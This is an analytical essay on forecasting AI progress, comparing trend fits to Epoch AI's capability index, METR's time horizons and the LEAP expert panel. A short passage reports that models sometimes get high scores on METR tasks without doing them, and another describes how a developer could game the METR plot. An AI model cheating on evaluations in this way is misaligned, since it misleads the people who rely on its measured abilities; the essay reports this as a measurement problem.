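The alarm raises the probability of a doubling in the speed of progress from 10% to 19%, so progress most likely hasn't doubled in speed. The probability would be 39% with the lowest false-alarm rate and 14% with the highest. Even a procedure that never missed a doubling would raise it only to 23%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the probability from 10% to about 3%.

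After an alarm, there is a 19% chance that the pace has risen from 14 points a year to 28. The average forecast for the next year's gain is therefore 16.7 points, up from 15.4 before the alarm, so a forecaster who expected 14 shouldn't switch to 28. The main change is in the upper tail, where a gain of 28 points is now about twice as likely as before.

A second alarm from a separate measure would help more if its errors were independent of the first's. METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, but many of the same models set records in both series. Ho and colleagues recommend using alarms only as a prompt to investigate further. Lowering their threshold enough to flag the 2024 value of 1.95 would have produced more false alarms.

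### How much history to use

Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, extending the trend in the records as of the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out. The forecast slightly underestimated the following year's records. They chose that date because it was close to the worst case, and they report a larger shortfall when they include data from before 2023.

Deciding how far back the data should go is an old problem in economics. A short window adapts quickly to a change of trend but gives a noisy estimate, because it contains few observations. A long window reduces the noise but includes data from before the change. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that discarding all data from before a break in the trend, which is the usual advice, can make forecasts worse. Older data bias the forecast but also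 reduce its variance, and the lower variance can more than offset the bias. This is most likely if the break is small, if few observations have come in since, or if the data are noisy.

A simplified version of the problem shows why. Suppose the average quarterly gain changes by Δ at a known date, with n₁ quarters of data before the change and n₂ after it, and each quarter's gain has random noise with standard deviation s. The average of the later quarters is unbiased, with an expected squared error of s²/n₂. The average of all the quarters has a smaller variance, s²/(n₁ + n₂), but a bias of Δ·n₁/(n₁ + n₂). Comparing the two, using all the data is better when

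Δ² < s² (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For example, suppose the pace doubles from 2 points a quarter to 4 after eight quarters, and the noise is 3 points. Then Δ² is 4, and the right-hand side is 4.1 three quarters after the break and 3.4 after four. For the first three quarters, the forecaster does better by keeping all the old data, even if they know the pace has doubled.

The table applies the choice to the index. Each forecast extends a least-squares line fitted to the records available at the time, using scores from Epoch AI's December 2025 edition.

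| Data up to | Records used | Slope, points a year | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 2, from March 2023 | 0.8 | 127.2 | 142.3 (December 2024) |
| February 2024 | 6, from December 2021 | 9.0 | 137.1 | 142.3 |
| August 2024 | 5, from March 2023 | 3.1 | 132.8 | 150.0 (August 2025) |
| August 2024 | 9, from December 2021 | 8.3 | 140.3 | 150.0 |
| December 2024 | 5, from April 2024 | 21.2 | 161.8 | 154.0 (November 2025) |
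| December 2024 | 11, from December 2021 | 9.3 | 146.1 | 154.0 |

The long window did better in the first two pairs, where the short one gave too much weight to the quiet year after GPT-4. By December 2024 the short window contained only records from after the estimated break, as is usually recommended. It covered just eight months of unusually fast gains, so it gave a slope of 21 points a year, and its forecast was 7.8 points too high. The long window's forecast was 7.9 points too low.

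The AI Digest forecasts for FrontierMath were wrong in the same two ways: they were too low before o3's score and too high after it. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest that the window contain at least two or three times as many records as the model has unknown parameters. A straight line has two parameters, so it needs at least four to six records. The February 2024 line, fitted to two records, falls short of that minimum, and the five-record lines barely meet it.

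When the date and size of a break are uncertain, Pesaran and Timmermann propose two other approaches. One is to use the window length that would have best forecast the most recent observations, which works well for large, clear breaks. The other is to average the forecasts from several windows, either equally or with more weight on those that have recently been accurate. Averaging is likely to work better for small breaks.

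The simple average of the two December 2024 forecasts is 153.9, which is almost exactly the actual result, but that was luck. For the two earlier dates, both forecasts were too low, so the average would have been less accurate than the long window alone. Averaging helps when the windows err in opposite directions. Otherwise, it only protects against picking the worse window.

No choice of window could have fully corrected the February 2024 forecast, because the estimated break came after it. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no new break occurs in the period being forecast. That assumption is doubtful in AI, so a forecast based on any window needs a wider spread than one calculated only from the scatter around its trend line.

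### The record since, and a forecast for 2026

The faster pace has continued. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025 with a score of 154.0. At 15.5 points a year, the record would reach about 166 by early September 2026. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, a score of 167. Between GPT-5 and Astra, the record rose by almost 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models.

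A few days before Astra came out, the index seemed to be stalling again. The record had risen only from 161.7 in April to 162.5 in June, and neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had beaten it in July. By 27 August the record was 2.5 points below the trend line, but it was still inside the 90% range of 161.7 to 170.5, so the shortfall was within normal variation. Astra then scored 1.7 points above the line.

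In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, forecast a record of 169 for the end of the year. She noted that the top score was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, which would bring it to 169.5 after a full year. She calculated that 169 corresponds to about 85% on the three original tiers of FrontierMath, but she expected a score nearer 80% because progress usually slows near the top of a benchmark.

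Cotra's forecast looks good so far, with Astra at 167. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 169.9 on 31 December, with a 90% range of 166.2 to 176.3. A rise of 14 points a year from Astra's score would give 171.6. Cotra's figure may turn out slightly low, but the record could stay at 167 if no stronger model comes out in time. The Manifold traders' median forecast, which was near 174, would require a larger gain.

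Cotra gave 20th and 80th percentiles for revenue and several other quantities, but only a median for the index, so her forecast doesn't include a probability of another regime change. Her forecast of METR's time horizon in the same post became outdated much sooner. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that it already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

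## METR's time horizon: exponential and S-curve forecasts compared

Cotra forecast that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but she soon thought this was too low. In February 2026, three researchers used METR's data to argue that the horizon might soon stop growing. The time horizon has no maximum, so it could grow exponentially for years or level off at any value, and a forecaster has to choose which curve to extend.

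### From task results to a trend

METR gives each model a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs it six times on each. For most tasks it pays skilled people to do the same work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then fits an S-curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

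Success rates on individual tasks vary a lot around the average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who knows the code would usually be faster.

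To get a trend, METR takes the models that set records and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

ln h = a + b × release date

A straight line with slope b on this scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/b. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time depends on both the suite and the starting year.

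| Models released | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The new suite's doubling time since 2019 still uses the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't retest. The post-2023 doubling time fell by a fifth, mostly because the tasks changed. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower on the new suite than on the old one, while GPT-5's was 55% higher, which makes the trend line steeper.

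At the new suite's three rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 a year. Choosing among them means choosing which period of data to fit, as with the capability index, though a forecaster can also mix the rates.

The rates are fairly robust to errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis treating those times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR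 had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

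This probably makes growth in 2023 and 2024, when the leading models crossed that range, look faster than it was, but it can't explain the growth that followed. On the new suite, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. All of that growth was above the easy range.

### The case for an S-curve

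Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a single S-curve to METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

h = γσ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling. METR considered such a curve in its original paper and placed the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

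They also proposed an explanation. Base models, in their account, improved exponentially while developers scaled up data and model size, then levelled off as further scaling became too expensive. Reasoning training arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and kept overall ability rising. Their second model therefore multiplies two parts:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026, then levels off while METR's line keeps climbing.

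A series of S-curves can imitate an exponential because the curves are multiplied together. If ability is a product of several S-curves with staggered inflections, its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Each technology's curve contributes its full rate well before its inflection and almost nothing well after it. Ability therefore keeps growing exponentially as long as some technology is still in its early phase, and flattens after the last inflection.

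Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a plain product of evenly spaced S-curves. In that version, growth can only slow down, because each inflection removes one contribution and nothing adds a new one. In METR's data, however, growth speeds up after 2024. The model Ge and colleagues fitted can reproduce a speed-up because its reasoning part takes effect partway through, but the theorem alone doesn't explain one.

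On this view, extending METR's line assumes that another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come in time. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They also list weaknesses in their analysis. For example, they judged every curve on the data used to fit it, and their two-part model has more parameters than METR's line.

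### What happened next

The single S-curve's ceiling follows from its inflection date, because an S-curve is at exactly half its ceiling at that point. On the old suite, which Ge and colleagues used, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes that July. Interpolating to the inflection date, 6 June, gives 103 minutes, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. Doubling the o3 or Grok 4 figure instead gives a ceiling of 3.1 or 3.6 hours, respectively.

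METR had already estimated a horizon above that ceiling for one model, Claude Opus 4.5. It added the model to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite. That is 40% above the ceiling, but the 95% interval is 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the true value could be below it.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That figure comes from the new suite, on which recent models tend to score higher. Raising the single S-curve's ceiling by 55%, the largest increase for any model that METR retested, brings it to 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval. METR then estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the interval for that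 estimate as 8.5 to 55 hours, so no reasonable adjustment for the suite reconciles the single S-curve with it.

The two-part model takes longer to test because its forecast doesn't diverge from METR's trend until July. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives a time horizon of roughly 6 hours in June 2026, when the model's reasoning component is at half its final height. If base ability has nearly levelled off, as the theory holds, the model's predicted horizon can at most double from there, to around 12 or 13 hours on the old suite and perhaps 20 on the new one.

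METR published its next large update on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work-week horizon is about double the longest the two-part model seems to allow, though METR had changed its tasks again.

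METR's long-run trend line also forecast poorly. The table starts from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in late November 2025 and projects it forward at each doubling time. Forecasters would normally extend the fitted line instead of a single point, but that would barely change how the rates compare.

| Doubling time | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
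|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 7 hours | 9 hours | 15 hours |
| 131 days | 8 hours | 11 hours | 24 hours |
| 89 days | 9 hours | 15 hours | 48 hours |
| METR's estimate | about 12 hours | at least 16 hours | about 40 hours |

The seven-month doubling time was too slow at every step, and the rate since 2024 came closest. The shortest window would therefore have been the best choice for the time horizon, but for the capability index it gave a forecast that was too high at the end of 2024. The record doesn't support a general rule in favour of long or short windows.

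None of this refutes the idea that growth needs new breakthroughs. Someone who believes it can raise the S-curves' ceilings or add a third curve for whatever arrived in 2026. But a model that can gain a component after every surprise forecasts nothing unless it specifies when the next one will arrive. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, offered a more testable argument for a slowdown. It predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

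Growth could also become faster than exponential if AI speeds up AI research. METR looked for this inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's internal capability index rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't examine the case properly.

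The public horizons show no such acceleration. The doubling time in the November update is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is slightly longer than the 89 days in January's table, although different tasks could explain the difference.

### Hours or log-hours

Ge and colleagues disagreed with METR about the inflection partly because the two groups measured errors differently. Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve by minimising the squared error in minutes, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon.

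One S-curve has a ceiling of 206 minutes, reaches half that on 6 June 2025, and passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes. Extended back to March 2023, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 seconds. METR measured 5.4 minutes on the old suite, so the curve is too low by a factor of nearly 90.

In minutes, the GPT-4 error is 5.3, about the same as putting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 178 instead of 173. In logarithms, the GPT-4 error is 4.5 and the other is 0.03, so after squaring, the GPT-4 error counts more than 20,000 times as much. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons rose fairly steadily during 2025, by some tens of minutes at a time. A steady rise in minutes looks like the middle of an S-curve. A fit in logarithms must also match GPT-2 and GPT-4, and a straight line does well over that range.

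The errors in METR's estimates are roughly proportional to the horizons. Opus 4.5's old interval ran from the estimate divided by about 2.6 to the estimate multiplied by about 4.4, a span of hundreds of minutes, while GPT-4's spanned only about 8 minutes. A five-minute error matters much more for GPT-4 than for Opus 4.5, so the logarithmic fit is the better default. Giving recent models more weight can still be reasonable if the process has changed, but a forecaster can do that openly by dropping old models or down-weighting them.

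The published errors help little in choosing between the curves. The single S-curve has a mean error of 27 squared minutes, the two-part model 204 and METR's simpler exponential 340. A version of the two-part model that uses exponentials instead of S-curves has an error of 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues fitted these two exponential models differently, one to the task results and the other to the logarithms of the horizons, and they acknowledge that such comparisons aren't fair.

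### Ceilings that the data cannot fix

METR gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve to its trend. It has seen no slowdown, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

The algebra is short. Let E be the exponential that an S-curve follows at the start. Then

h = E/(1 + E/γ), so h/E = 1 − h/γ

The S-curve falls below its exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 10% lower at 10%. A forecaster would have to detect a 9% gap to tell whether the present horizon is a tenth or a hundredth of the ceiling, but the 95% interval for a single model can extend to more than twice the estimate. Even at the inflection point, the S-curve is half the exponential, a difference about the size of the measurement error for one model.

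A made-up example shows how this affects a forecast. Suppose horizons measured at three equally spaced dates are 50 minutes, 100 minutes and a third value. If the third value is between 100 and 200 minutes, exactly one S-curve passes through all three points.

| Third horizon | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 160 minutes | 250 minutes |
| 180 minutes | 500 minutes |
| 190 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| 195 minutes | 2,000 minutes |
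| 200 minutes | none |

Raising the last measurement by about 5%, from 190 to 200 minutes, moves the ceiling from 17 hours to infinity. More data points help only slightly if they all lie on the early part of the curve. A forecaster who expects a plateau therefore needs a reason from outside the series, such as a limit on spending or training data, and a wide distribution for when that limit will start to slow progress.

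### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra made her forecast on 14 January, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. Extending the seven-month doubling time would have given slightly under 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up recently. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

If growth starts from 289 minutes, the value METR had published by then, these figures correspond to doubling times of 245, 174 and 132 days. Doubling every 109 days, the rate since 2024 on the old suite, would give 62 hours. If her distribution was roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, she gave a result that high only about a 5% chance. METR's January table wasn't out yet, but METR had already noted in its original paper, based on six data points, that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five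 months.

Cotra's forecast for Epoch AI's capability index, made in the same post, implies that she should have forecast a longer horizon. She expected the index to gain 15 points in 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index go with one doubling of the 80% horizon, and METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends. By that rule, a 15-point gain corresponds to three doublings, from about 5 hours to nearly 40, which was the 80th percentile of her horizon forecast.

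After Opus 4.6 came out in February, the horizon had to double only once in the remaining eleven months, from 12 hours, to reach the median forecast of 24. Even the slowest of METR's three growth rates would have taken it to 38 hours. In her March post, Cotra, who had since joined METR, guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Her January distribution gives a figure that high about a 1% chance.

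The January forecast put too much weight on the long-run trend and too little on the possibility that 2024 had changed it. The March revision may be slightly too high. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September and the doubling time is 3.6 months, it will be about 85 hours at the end of December. METR could also publish only a lower bound, in which case scoring the forecast would require a method for censored outcomes.

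### How the measure ran out

As models improved, METR ran short of tasks that the models failed. Of the 228 tasks in its January suite, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. According to Metavert, only 5 tasks take 16 hours or more. By Cotra's count, of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged suite "now nearly saturated".

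When so few tasks are hard enough to matter, each one has a large effect on the estimated horizon. Suppose that five tasks of about the same length determined a model's horizon, and that β is 1. Solving three of them instead of two would raise the success rate from 40% to 60% and multiply the horizon by 2.25, the same increase as three and a half months of progress at the fastest rate in the January table. The real estimate uses all the tasks, which reduces the effect, but METR still considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

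The newsletter Understanding AI concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact. The November update makes the acceleration look more likely to be real, because Astra's horizon on longer tasks is still far above what the older rates would give.

The same scarcity had worried people when horizons were shorter. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that then determined the best models' horizons, roughly one and a half to four hours. Most were hacking exercises and machine-learning problems, and METR's task list describes each one. A developer could therefore train a model on similar problems and lengthen its horizon without making it much better at anything else.

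Cheating added another uncertainty. Models sometimes find a way to get a high score without doing the task, and METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which represents more than a year of progress even if time horizons double every 89 days.

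Longer tasks solve only part of the problem. Cotra doubts that horizons of several weeks mean the same thing as horizons of an hour. A team can divide most month-long projects into shorter pieces, but five people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test. If models could do 80-hour tasks consistently and split larger projects well, their horizon on such projects might be practically unlimited. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project precisely enough could take two months. A colleague of hers has suggested instead measuring a task by how long a whole team would need.

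### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 Naam argued that METR's graph and the forecasts built on it badly misrepresent what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google had published data on how often AI agents succeed at internal research tasks of different lengths. Agents reach 80% success on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

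He calculates that METR-style 80% horizons estimated from index scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October, so the gap is widening.

METR had warned of such a gap on its time horizons page, which says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's work, because the professional knows the project and because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Naam grants this, but notes that METR had put the difference between a newcomer and an expert at up to tenfold. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

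His choice of an 80% success rate also matters a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two groups of longer tasks. One can roughly estimate horizons by treating these as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and drawing a straight line through the log-odds of success.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
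| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since his includes the adjustment and this one doesn't. The calculation also extends the line far below the tasks OpenAI reported. Still, it suggests that progress on real work was slow only by the 80% standard. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months.

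Success in these data falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon, compared with a quarter when β is 1. Task length seems to predict difficulty less well in real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models.

A researcher who checks every result can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs a success rate of at least 80%. Even the 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is about one-eighteenth of the work week METR reported for Astra.

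A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts by five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. But horizons differ widely between kinds of work. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Other tests from the same month support Naam's main point. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its capability index.

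METR's update found a similar weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

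The disagreement is now about how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to work like this. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had inferred very short timelines from the trends in METR's and Epoch AI's data. That inference holds only if the gains carry over to a large extent. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of reasons for doubt: a program scores every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. The horizon could therefore keep doubling every few months while performance on messier work improves at a different rate.

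## The LEAP panel: forecasts overtaken before their deadline

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, began asking a standing panel for new AI forecasts about once a month. It plans to continue for at least three years. AI systems have already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts, including some for 2030.

### The panel and its questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys of the panel, known as LEAP, which had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts, chosen as the kind of people policymakers would consult, were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

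Each survey has five or six questions. When the question asks about a quantity, such as a benchmark score, members see the latest value and the rules for settling the question, then usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000 and members of the public $8 a survey, with prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90.

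The institute compares the groups mainly by the median of their members' medians. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of 68 comparable forecasts and more on 21%. The gap between individuals was small. A randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

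Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists completed a survey, though others joined on a colleague's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances. This barely changed the results, but reweighting can't account for differences they didn't record.

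### FrontierMath

In the first survey, members forecast what the record score on FrontierMath would be at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The forecasts covered Tiers 1–3 but not the harder Tier 4. The record at the time was 19%.

| End of | Experts' median | Median expert's 25th to 75th percentiles | Middle half of experts' medians | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 27–38% | 27% |
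| 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 41–70% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | 60–90% | 50% |

The 2025 result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. This was an ordinary miss, above the experts' median but just inside the median expert's range. The large miss came in 2026, when the record reached 94% by September, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That was 39 points above the experts' median for the end of 2027, and slightly above the median expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030.

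The record stood at 19% in April 2025 and gained about 1.1 in log-odds by the end of that year. It then gained 3.1 in about nine months. The experts' medians implied a gain of about 1.0 over 2026 and 2027 combined.

Forecasters had used the S-curve to argue for both high and low forecasts. One with a high forecast expected gains to speed up as scores approached 50%, while many with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was over. But an S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so with scores at 19%, the fastest progress could be over only if the ceiling was below 38%. Some members offered reasons for a low ceiling, such as a shortage of human-written mathematics to train on.

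The 94% may come from a different version of the test than the one the panel forecast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 295 problems in Tiers 1–3. Wrong official answers lower scores, as flawed tests did on SWE-bench Verified, so models can probably score higher on the corrected set. In the extreme case where every error was a wrong official answer, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 58% on the original.

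The panel's rules cover such a change. The institute will try to have current models tested on the April 2025 version and, if that is impossible, settle the question with at least three outside experts. The official result could therefore be well below 94%. A result of 58% would still be above the experts' median for 2027, but below the 75% they forecast for 2030.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP panel members forecast the record score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast soon after the survey closed, scoring 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

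A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models solved one each. With so few problems, a 95% interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%.

Todd gives the record at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15. He may be counting a different model or a different quarter's problems. The median forecast for 2026 was far too low by either figure.

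The way the question resolves also favours high results, because the benchmark's problems change but a later, lower score can't undo the 33%. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average has a 16% chance of solving at least five out of 15 in one set, but a 51% chance of doing so at least once in four separate sets.

Superforecasters raised the same problem about ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with a superforecaster baseline from 2024. Their median date for an AI system to beat that baseline was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who warned that with enough attempts, some system would eventually beat the baseline by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the quotation shows that a forecaster can predict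 an early date without having a high opinion of AI.

### The 80% time horizon

In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year, from a starting value of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median and was within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

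For the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, it would have to double about every seven months, METR's long-run rate. If it doubled every 131 days, METR's rate since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours. Those rates are for the 50% horizon, but the horizon being forecast follows a similar trend. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

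The median expert also gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If it stood at 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, doubling every seven months would take it to eight hours around September 2027. It would take until 2030 only if the doubling time lengthened to more than two years. Some members may have expected a slowdown, but others probably answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

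METR's November figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. If that ratio also holds for Astra, its 80% horizon could be as high as about eight hours, although METR had changed its tasks.

### Todd's review of his own forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared his forecasts and other people's with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that experts had done somewhat better, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Three of the outcomes he had forecast for the panel fell inside his intervals, but his other two forecasts, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low.

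Todd writes that he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but the panel's question had no 2026 deadline. He may have given the wrong year, since his figure is close to the experts' 31% for the end of 2025. If so, he missed by 9 points. A forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 would be 62 points below September's 94%.

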